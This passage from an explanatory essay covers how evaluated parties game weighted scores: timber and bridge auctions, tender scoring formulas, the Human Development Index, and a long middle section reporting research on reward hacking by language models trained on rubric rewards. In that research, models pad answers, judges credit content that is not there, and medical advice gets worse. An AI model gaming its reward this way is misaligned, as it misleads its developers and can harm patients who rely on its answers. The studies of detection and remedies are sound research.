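Even that 2% doesn't measure extra profit, because firms that expected to pay less than their bids could afford to bid more. When the official share was wrong by five more percentage points, the gap between bid and payment widened by about $4 per thousand board feet, a standard measure of timber volume. Winning bids were also about $3.20 higher, so the Forest Service lost only about 76 cents. Athey and Levin conclude that competition removed most of the advantage. The estimate is imprecise, and their data are also consistent with a loss of up to about $3.70. Using a more elaborate analysis in their working paper, they found a statistically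 significant loss of similar size.

In 17% of the sales, a losing bid would have brought in more money at the quantities actually cut. The difference came to $5.39 million, or 1.7% of total revenue. The Forest Service couldn't simply have collected this by changing the rule, because firms would have bid differently.

Many winners spread the amount they bid above the minimum price over both species, although an informed firm that didn't mind risk would have put all of it on one. The people Athey and Levin interviewed mentioned only risk as a reason, though the winners might have wanted to avoid attention from officials.

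A skewed bid also gives the winner a reason to change the quantities after the auction. A logger who has promised a high price for hemlock gains by breaking poor hemlock logs so that they don't count as saleable timber. One official said the Forest Service watched cutting closely when bids were especially skewed. Such manipulation probably doesn't explain the main finding, because the second-highest bidders skewed their bids in the right direction just as often as the winners did, and they never cut any timber.

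The Forest Service restricted skewing directly in 1993. A firm's bid on any one species, as a multiple of the minimum price, could no longer be more than twice the multiple for its bid as a whole. A firm bidding 1.5 times the minimum overall could therefore bid at most three times the minimum for hemlock.

### Bridge repairs in Massachusetts

*Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2023) studies 440 bridge projects run by the Massachusetts Department of Transportation. The median project had six bidders and 67 items. For each item, the data include the department's estimates of quantity and cost, every bidder's unit price and the quantity eventually used.

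Firms bid higher unit prices on items whose quantities later exceeded the official figure and lower prices on items whose quantities fell short. This pattern was strongest among winning bidders. But most unit prices were far from zero, even though no firm had ever been significantly penalized for a near-zero price. Firms also bid less on items whose quantities were harder to predict. Both findings are consistent with contractors giving up some expected profit to reduce risk.

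The department could remove the motive to skew by paying a fixed sum for the whole job, because 19 and 1 would then earn the same as 10 and 10. But the contractor would have to pay for any extra materials itself and would raise its bid to cover the risk. *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure* summarises simulations in which fixed payments raise the department's spending by 42% in the median auction. The increase would be 96% if the same bidders took part, but fixed payments drive out some of the less efficient and more cautious firms, which offsets more than half of the extra cost.

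These results come from a model, and the size of the effect depends on how the model is built. In an earlier version, Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2019) estimated a median increase of 85%. The main model also assumes that contractors can't influence quantities. This is plausible for most items, because a manager on site must approve every change, but less so for items with substitutes, such as different signs for diverting traffic. Winners had bid especially low on some of these items that were never used, which suggests they planned to use an alternative. Even when the researchers assumed that contractors had caused every profitable overrun, fixed payments cost substantially more.

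Better estimates of quantities would not necessarily reduce spending. In the simulations, removing the uncertainty while leaving firms' predictions unchanged cuts median spending by 14.5%. But if firms also learn the exact quantities, they stop making mistakes that used to save the department money, and median spending rises by nearly 2% once changes in who bids are included.

The department reserves the right to reject heavily skewed bids. By 2019 it had never successfully enforced this right, and most bids met the condition for rejection. Bidders' protests also defeated a 2017 proposal for a minimum price on every item. In slides that predate their 2022 paper, Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated that a minimum of 25% of the market rate would save about 3.2%, because it would limit how much risk firms take on.

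Since 2015, a narrower limit has applied to mobilization, the cost of getting people and equipment to the site. According to the law firm Hinckley Allen, a bid for this item may not exceed 3% of the rest of the contract. In 2018 the state attorney general's office considered a protest about a low bidder whose mobilization price was well above that limit.

### Points that depend on rivals' prices

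The formulas so far give a bid the same score whoever else takes part. Many buyers instead give the lowest price full marks and mark every other bid relative to it. Suppose a buyer awards up to 60 points for quality and calculates the points for price as

40 × lowest price ÷ own price.

Firm A scores 50 points for quality and bids a price of 100, while firm B scores 44 and bids 80. B has the lowest price and gets all 40 price points, while A gets 32, so B wins by 84 to 82. Then a third firm bids 50 for work that scores zero for quality. It has no chance of winning, but its low price reduces A's price points to 20 and B's to 25. A now wins by 70 to 69, although neither A nor B has changed its offer.

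If the lowest price is L, B leads A by L ÷ 10 points on price. A leads by 6 points on quality, so A outscores B whenever the lowest bid is below 60. A could get a friendly company to submit such a bid. That would be bid rigging, which is illegal, but an honest bid from a firm that misjudged the job has the same effect. *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), a note by the London barristers' chambers Monckton Chambers, describes a similar reversal caused by a cheap, low-quality bid.

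How often this changes the result is less clear. A report published by Konkurrensverket (2009), Sweden's competition authority, concluded that reasonable changes in the lowest price were unlikely to alter the outcome in most tenders, but that in many of them a marginal change to an irrelevant bid might well be enough. *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender* (Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij, 2017) compared 38 formulas for combining price and quality and concluded that the choice of formula critically affects who wins. Portugal prohibits relative scoring in public procurement, but most countries allow it.

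In the extreme case, a firm bids zero. BTO Solicitors (2016), a Scottish law firm, describes a tender with 75% of the marks for quality and 25% for price in which one firm bid £0. The formula gave every rival no marks for price, and would have done the same to a rival that bid one penny. The zero bid therefore gave the firm a 25-point lead on price, even though the buyer had wanted quality to dominate.

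If the buyer marks each item separately, a firm can combine this trick with an unbalanced bid. An article in Local Government Lawyer gives an example with two products, shown here with invented prices. The buyer expects to order equal numbers of each and awards 50 points per product.

| Company | Price of first product | Price of second product | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 50 |
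| C | 90 | 10 | 50 |

A and B would cost the buyer the same, but A wins easily. B and C tie, although C charges nine times as much for the first product. Scoring the total cost of the expected order would give A and B equal marks and C a much lower mark.

### Abnormally low bids and fixed reference prices

Buyers can exclude some of these bids before they calculate any points. Under the European Union's 2014 procurement directive, a public buyer must ask a firm to explain a price that appears abnormally low, and may reject the bid if the explanation doesn't account for the price. Britain's Procurement Act 2023 allows a buyer to disregard such a bid, but only after giving the firm a chance to show that it can do the work for that price. These rules mainly protect the buyer from a contractor that can't deliver. They protect firm B only if the buyer also leaves the rejected bid out when scoring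 the remaining bids.

A careful sham bid could also pass such a check. If a third firm offers a quality of 30 at a price of 59, it scores 70, while A beats B 73.6 to 73.5. Spare capacity or cheaper suppliers might explain why the third firm's price is about a quarter below B's, and a minimum quality of 30 wouldn't exclude its bid.

A fixed reference price makes the sham bid pointless. If the buyer announces a reference price R and awards

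40 × (R − own price) ÷ R

points for price, no bid affects another's score. With R at 100, B wins by 52 to 50 whether or not a third firm takes part. The buyer has to choose R carefully, because it sets the exchange rate between price and quality. With R at 200, each unit of price costs only 0.2 points instead of 0.4, and A wins by 70 to 68. A buyer that uses the lowest bid in the formula has the same choice to make, but leaves it to whichever firm bids lowest. Taking the average of the bids as the reference doesn't help, because, as BTO Solicitors point out, firms would still be measured against each other.

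Kiiver and Kodym (2015), in *Price-quality ratios in value-for-money awards*, propose dividing quality by price instead of converting prices into points. B then beats A by 0.55 to 0.50, and the bid with no quality scores zero. But a firm offering a quality of 15 at a price of 20 would beat both with 0.75, so the buyer also needs a minimum quality standard.

A reference price works best when the buyer has a good idea of what the contract should cost. If R is too low, every serious bid may get zero or negative points for price. Rounding negative points up to zero would turn R into a cutoff.

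## Language models trained on weighted checklists

A bidder has to work out how to raise its score. When developers train a language model on a weighted score, the model generates many answers and training reinforces the ones that score well, so the score rises without anyone having to work out how.

Such training works best where a program can check the answer, as with maths problems and code. No program can check whether medical advice is good, so developers often use a rubric instead, which is a checklist of weighted criteria. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. The model in training is the proposer, and the developer is the evaluator.

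### From checklist to reward

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually without seeing the rubric.
2. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met for every answer.
3. A program adds up the weights and turns the total into a reward.
4. The training method adjusts the model so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

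*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study that mainly concerns medical rubrics, gives the usual formula for the third step:

reward = sum of (w × s) ÷ sum of the positive weights,

where w is a criterion's weight and s is 1 if the judge considers the criterion met and 0 if not. Criteria for things the answer should avoid have negative weights. The program then clips the result, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

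Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. An invented rubric gives 5 points for explaining when to seek urgent care, 2 for recommending fluids, 2 for explaining how to take a temperature, 1 for suggesting light clothing, and −4 for recommending aspirin, which is dangerous for children. An answer that only explains when to seek urgent care gets 5 of the 10 possible points, or 0.5. An answer with the three minor tips and nothing about urgent care also gets 0.5. An answer that recommends fluids and aspirin totals −2, which is clipped to 0, so further bad advice can't lower its reward.

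GRPO, the usual method for the fourth step, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount therefore does no harm, just as equal exaggeration by every applicant did not change the funder's ranking. But suppose the judge gave the last answer 0.2 for something it doesn't contain. Its correct reward is 0.4, below the corrected average of 0.45, so training reinforced an answer it should have discouraged. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) found that correcting a single mark can reverse an answer's standing like this.

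### Rewards that rise while answers get worse

Before rubrics became common, developers mostly relied on reward models trained on people's choices between answers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which training optimised heavily for such a model's score. A more trusted "gold" score rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern in their small environments.

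Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate questions with rubrics written by physicians, and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much, so they could afford it only for these tests. The model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

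A judge that was merely stricter would give lower scores throughout, but its scores wouldn't fall while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge may still have unfairly marked down the style the model developed, and Yang and colleagues accept that the diverging curves can't rule this out.

### Judges that give credit too easily

Even if the developer chose sensible criteria, a rubric reward can fail to match an answer's quality. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. "Reward hacking" is the field's term for an AI system gaming its reward during training.

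Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models from different companies also graded the answers, but its grades weren't used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92.1% of the criteria in each field.

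Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

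By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that no panel member marked as met. The share rose similarly in versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

The rate can also rise just because real progress slows. If the judge credits 60 criteria correctly and 40 wrongly in one period, the rate is 40%. If it credits 20 correctly and 40 wrongly in the next, the rate rises to 67% with the same number of mistakes. But quality also appeared to fall on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain on that test between steps 200 and 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept its gain.

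The strong judge's exploitation rates are harder to interpret, because the panel may be wrong when it rejects a credit the judge gave. On a separate set of answers marked by medical experts, the judge scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, about the same as the panel members, who scored 79.7 to 80.9.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause.

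- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35%, the answer didn't state what the criterion required, and the judge inferred it or overlooked the gap.
- In 29%, the judge accepted something related, such as an answer on the right topic that never made the required claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

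Running a panel throughout training is expensive, so they also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, collected ten answers per question, and compared how likely the model was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrowed as the panel's score rose, with a correlation of at least 0.91 in every run. It was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the end of the run, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop earlier.

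### What the rubric leaves out

A strong judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare medical answers from the original model and the version trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

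One explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Criteria of that kind held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or avoiding something held 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should mention, but not every way an answer might mislead or ramble. After training, answers met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but their share of correctness and avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of omitted criteria predicts this sort of loss when scored and omitted qualities compete.

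This evidence is correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on rubrics with the missing criteria added. Even in the comparison without a rubric, they told the judges to score an answer with many items and several errors lower than a shorter, accurate one. That standard is reasonable, but it favours the original model's style.

Overall quality fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, it fell by 0.95 points with the stronger judge and 2.26 with the weaker one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

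### Is the sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the grader. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed, question-specific rubrics, which are similar in kind to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

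Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a wordy answer.

As in the earlier model of effort, the proposed explanation is that training improves whatever earns points most easily. A language model can add a reminder about fluids to almost any answer, but deciding correctly whether a patient needs urgent care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks.

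The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, scores criteria in groups. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go, and rewrites each group as a short description. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every requirement in the group. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the answer fail the whole group whatever else it contains.

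If the criteria are independent, a small increase in the chance of meeting one of them raises the expected reward in proportion to

the group's share of the weight × the chance of meeting all the others in the group.

Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria in two groups of three. In one group, the model meets a hard criterion 30% of the time and two easy ones 90% of the time. Under a plain sum, one more percentage point on any criterion adds 0.17 points to a reward out of 100. Under grouping, it adds 0.41 points for the hard criterion, about three times the 0.14 it adds for each easy one.

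### Testing the reward before training

The researchers also checked what each reward would encourage before using it for training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one kind of edit at a time, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. In the middle column, the criteria keep their original wording and only their grouping changes.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped only | ProRubric |
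|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The last row gives an idea of the noise. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the score far more than deleting the most important advice lowers it. A developer can easily run this test on any rubric.

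The third row doesn't fit the researchers' explanation well. They argue that a summed score lets a model make up for missing the critical decision, yet deleting the key recommendation lowers the score only slightly under ProRubric too. The grouped rubrics seem to help mainly because they no longer reward padding.

### How much grouping recovered

The next table gives the results after training, as averages over three runs for each trained version.

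| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Grouped only | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

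Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and improved coverage. ProRubric did slightly better, but its appropriateness stayed well below that of the untrained model, whose short, cautious answers met few of the detailed requirements. ProRubric still sums the groups' weights, so a model trained with it can raise its score by adding material.

Length alone doesn't explain the results, because ProRubric's answers were longer than the shortened ones and did much better on appropriateness. The shortened answers are an incomplete control, since they were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from formatting and duplicates didn't help either.

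Giving one overall mark for the whole checklist worked as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that allowed partial credit for each group. The researchers therefore claim only that scoring each criterion separately and adding the results is a bad rule, not that requiring every criterion in a group is the best one.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With a weighted sum, the penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. With ProRubric and a mild penalty, appropriateness stayed at 48.0 and coverage still rose to 30.5.

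In medicine, a simpler method did better than any of these. The researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under a rubric. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Picking the best of six selects for rubric score much less strongly than hundreds of training steps do, which may be why the same kind of rubric did so little harm. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the examples came with the dataset rather than from the model's own attempts. This version also lost 5.7 points on a medical exam, while ProRubric's score barely changed.

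Language models produced all these scores, and the size of the measured effects depends on which model does the marking. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It recorded a 28.1-point fall in appropriateness under the weighted sum, but a judge from the same family as the training judge recorded a fall of only 8.2 points. When two judges compared whole answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum, but they disagreed about whether ProRubric improved on the untrained model.

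The effect also varied by subject. On four general criteria used for every subject, training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

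### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the sum but made it less predictable. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at every step. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organised" gets no reward for the summary when that criterion is removed.

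The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Criteria removed | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

Removing 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, scored even lower, at 27.0.

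Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. The peaks were similar, so a developer who regularly checked the model with a stronger judge could get much of the benefit by stopping training at the right time.

Random removal also works poorly when several criteria have nearly the same requirement. If three criteria repeat one requirement, removing each independently with 50% probability eliminates the requirement only 12.5% of the time, while removing them as a block with the same probability eliminates it 50% of the time. Block removal improved the 8-billion-parameter model's score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

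Nearly all these results come from single training runs, and the medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues twice trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions with half the criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, while the run that kept all the criteria averaged 23.2. The science results are more convincing because every model size improved, by 2 to 7 points.

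### Credit for content that isn't there

Fan and Yoon studied vacuous credit, their term for a judge crediting an answer for something it doesn't contain. In one example, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether this depended on the region. The rubric called for the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge credited it with asking.

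To find out how common this is, the researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. The exact figures depend on whether GPT-5.5 deleted everything relevant.

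MetaRubric has the judge score from 0 to 1 whether an answer satisfies each criterion, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three scores, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earn 0.1. For some tasks, a separate small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the trained model's answer, and that answer earns a bonus if it contains the facts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the trained model fails most often, and rewrites unclear criteria. It accepts a rewrite only if the judge then agrees better with a reference panel and a separate review finds that the meaning hasn't changed.

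PubMedQA is a useful test of this method because its questions about medical research have definite answers, so no judge is needed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | GRPO | Best other training method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric outperforms the best of the other published training algorithms by 0.2 to 1.8 points. With only one run for each setting, differences that small could be due to chance. Fan and Yoon emphasise its gains of 6 to 20.4 points over GRPO, but the other algorithms achieved most of those gains without MetaRubric's changes.

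The evidence checks also contributed less than the changes to the rubric. Removing the checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions by 1.22 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. But the final rubric wasn't much use by itself. A new model trained on it from the start scored 9.04, compared with 13.02 for MetaRubric and 10.56 for GRPO.

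### Judge, criteria or sum

The four studies suggest different causes. Mahmoud and colleagues point to lenient judges and missing criteria, and Fan and Yoon to lenient judges and vague criteria. Yang and colleagues emphasise that the criteria stay the same at every training step, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to summing the scores. All four teams trained small open models, mostly on medical questions, so it's unclear how far these explanations apply to the largest models.

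The evidence that the sum is at fault comes from the experiment in which the researchers grouped the criteria without rewording them, which raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. But keeping the sum and adding one criterion, that the answer should stick to the question and suit the person asking, raised it almost as much, to 34.2. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. Some improvement was likely, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Still, the results suggest that missing criteria matter about as much as the sum does. ProRubric's failure clauses also add requirements that the original rubrics lacked, so it changes more than how criteria are combined.

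The study also doesn't show that the training judge is unimportant. The researchers tried several judges for evaluation, but they used the same model to supply the rewards in all their rubric training. Before the answering model was trained on the weighted sum, a judge from the reward-supplying model's family passed 27.5% of the physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked as failed in the same answers. After training, it passed about 45%. Mahmoud and colleagues did vary the training judge, and the strong one at least halved the loss of quality, but they always used a weighted sum. So neither study shows how much a better judge would add to grouped criteria.

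Grouping criteria might make a weak judge more of a problem. The most common type of mistake Mahmoud and colleagues found was giving credit to answers that met only part of a criterion. ProRubric replaces 20 to 30 short criteria with a few long ones, each with several parts for the judge to check, so a developer who adopts it has more reason to pay for a strong judge.

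## Scores that are harder to game

Grouping a rubric's criteria helped because an answer could no longer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting several easy, optional ones. Any evaluator can similarly limit how much high scores on some criteria offset low scores on others. Hiding the weights, running audits and selecting less strongly on the score can also make gaming less rewarding. All of these changes have drawbacks, and some create new ways to game the score.

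### Limiting compensation

Suppose a funder marks proposals on two equally important criteria. It could average the two marks, take their geometric mean (the square root of their product) or count only the lower mark.

| Marks | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 20 | 60 | 44.7 | 20 |
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The two proposals have the same average, but the other formulas rank the balanced one first. That ranking is right if the funder's real goal is the product of benefit and feasibility, as in the earlier example.

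The choice of formula also changes what applicants gain from raising a mark. For the proposal with marks of 100 and 20, a one-point change in each mark has these effects on the total:

| Formula | Strong criterion | Weak criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | 0.22 | 1.12 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |

Under the geometric mean, a point on the weak criterion is worth five times a point on the strong one. An applicant that responds with real work will fix the project's main weakness, as the funder hopes. But the weak mark is also the most rewarding one to fake. A false claim that lifts it from 20 to 30 adds 5 points to the average and 10 to the geometric mean. The larger reward also encourages more faking. In the earlier model of distortion, inflation of the total rises with the square of the weight, so raising the weak mark's weight from 0.5 to 1.12 produces about five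 times as much inflation.

Honest mistakes on the weak criterion matter more too. If the mark of 20 could be off by 10 points either way, the average could range from 55 to 65, but the geometric mean could range from 31.6 to 54.8. Limiting compensation therefore works best when the criteria on which proposals tend to be weak are hard to fake and easy to mark. If feasibility marks depend on the applicant's own description of its plans, the funder may be giving the largest reward for the claim it can check least. A separate pass mark for each criterion has the same problem and creates a new cutoff for applicants to bunch at.

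The best-known case of this change is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Before 2010 the index was the average of the three components, and since then it has been their geometric mean (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). The UN changed the formula because it wanted to stop treating the three as perfect substitutes.

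Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out how much extra income would make up for a one-year fall in life expectancy and leave a country's HDI unchanged. The index uses the logarithm of income, so with income y and life expectancy L, a year of life is worth

- y × ln(y_max ÷ y_min) ÷ (L_max − L_min) under the average
- y × ln(y ÷ y_min) ÷ (L − L_min) under the geometric mean,

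where "max" and "min" mark the ends of each scale.

An invented country has an income of $200 per person, on a scale from $160 to $100,000, and a life expectancy of 50, on a scale from 20 to 80. An extra year of life expectancy raises its score as much as about $21 of extra income per person under the average, but only as much as $1.49 under the geometric mean. The second figure is lower because the geometric mean rewards proportional gains, and the country's income component is only 0.03, so a few extra dollars raise it by a large proportion.

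In the real index, Ravallion found that the switch lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. In Zimbabwe, the poorest, the new value was $0.51, so a policy that raised annual income by 52 cents per person but shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's HDI. In the richest countries a year of life was worth about $9,000, more than 17,000 times as much as in Zimbabwe, while income was 460 times as high.

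The economists Bill Easterly and Laura Freschi used Ravallion's work to argue that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. The head of research at the office that produces the index replied that critics should judge it by whether its method is sound, not by whether a region looks better or worse (Rodríguez, *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, 2010). That answers a complaint about rankings fairly, but not Ravallion's complaint, because the price the formula puts on a year of life is part of the method. A rejoinder, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and found that the geometric mean alone considerably lowered the scores of countries with low HDIs, which were disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa. The drop doesn't by itself prove that the new formula is wrong, because a geometric mean is never above the arithmetic mean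 and falls furthest below it when a country's scores are uneven.

It has been hard to find a formula that produces both sensible trade-offs and sensible rankings. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) wrote that the new version of the index (HDI) valued extra schooling at many times its economic return, and he proposed an alternative. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the kind of index he favoured has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings. Before changing a formula, an evaluator should therefore calculate its trade-offs at the extremes of the range as well as in the middle.

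### Hiding or randomising the weights

Applicants can't tailor their behavior to weights they don't know. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't predict which parts the test would cover. In 2004 Bevan and Hood made a similar case for less predictable assessment of English health services. The Kenyan phone experiment offers some support, since the standard rule was less accurate when participants knew the weights.

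Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when an employer benefits from keeping a worker uncertain about the weights. In their model, the employer wants the worker to put effort into two tasks, and only the worker knows which one is easier. A worker who knows the weights puts too much effort into the easier task. The employer can instead commit to choosing at random, after the worker has acted, between two pay formulas that each favour a different task.

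Suppose an applicant has ten days to improve a proposal. A day's work adds 6 points to criterion A or 5 points to criterion B. The funder either gives both criteria a weight of 0.5, or tosses a coin after the deadline to decide which gets 0.8 and which gets 0.2. The table shows the points added to the total.

| Use of the ten days | Equal weights | Coin favours A | Coin favours B | Average over both |
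|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 30 | 48 | 12 | 30 |
| Half on each | 27.5 | 29 | 26 | 27.5 |

An applicant that cares only about its average score spends all ten days on A under either rule. One that dislikes risk may give up 2.5 points on average to avoid the chance of gaining only 12.

Ederer and colleagues show that random weights help only when the worker knows something about the two tasks that the employer doesn't, the worker dislikes risk enough to work on both, and the employer strongly needs balanced effort. If any of these conditions is missing, some transparent scheme does better, because the employer must pay workers extra for bearing the risk. In the model, random weights beat every transparent scheme when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task.

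Ball reaches the opposite conclusion, that the best random linear score is no better than a fixed one. In his model, people don't mind risk, so they respond only to the average weight. Randomising around that average adds error without reducing the distortion. In the earlier example with a single feature, the best committed weight of 0.59 gave an error of 0.29. If the funder instead tossed a coin to choose between 0.39 and 0.79, applicants would distort the feature just as much and the error would rise to 0.34.

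The two results are compatible because Ball's evaluator wants an accurate estimate and gains nothing from distortion, while the employer in the other model wants useful work on both tasks. Ball also notes that random weights could discourage distortion if people disliked risk.

But a cutoff can make a cautious applicant take risks. If the applicant in the table needs 25 more points for approval, splitting the time guarantees success, while working only on A succeeds half the time. If it needs 40, splitting the time always fails, but working only on A still succeeds half the time. In the second case, random weights would encourage the lopsided proposals the funder wanted to avoid.

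Keeping fixed weights secret differs from drawing them at random because applicants may make different guesses about secret weights. Ball notes that secrecy could improve accuracy if it reduced everyone's return from distortion equally, but could reduce accuracy if people formed different beliefs. For example, an institute that employs a former assessor may guess the weights better than a newcomer can. Applicants may also be able to work out the weights if the funder tells them their marks and totals, since three sufficiently different low-risk proposals are enough to calculate all three weights.

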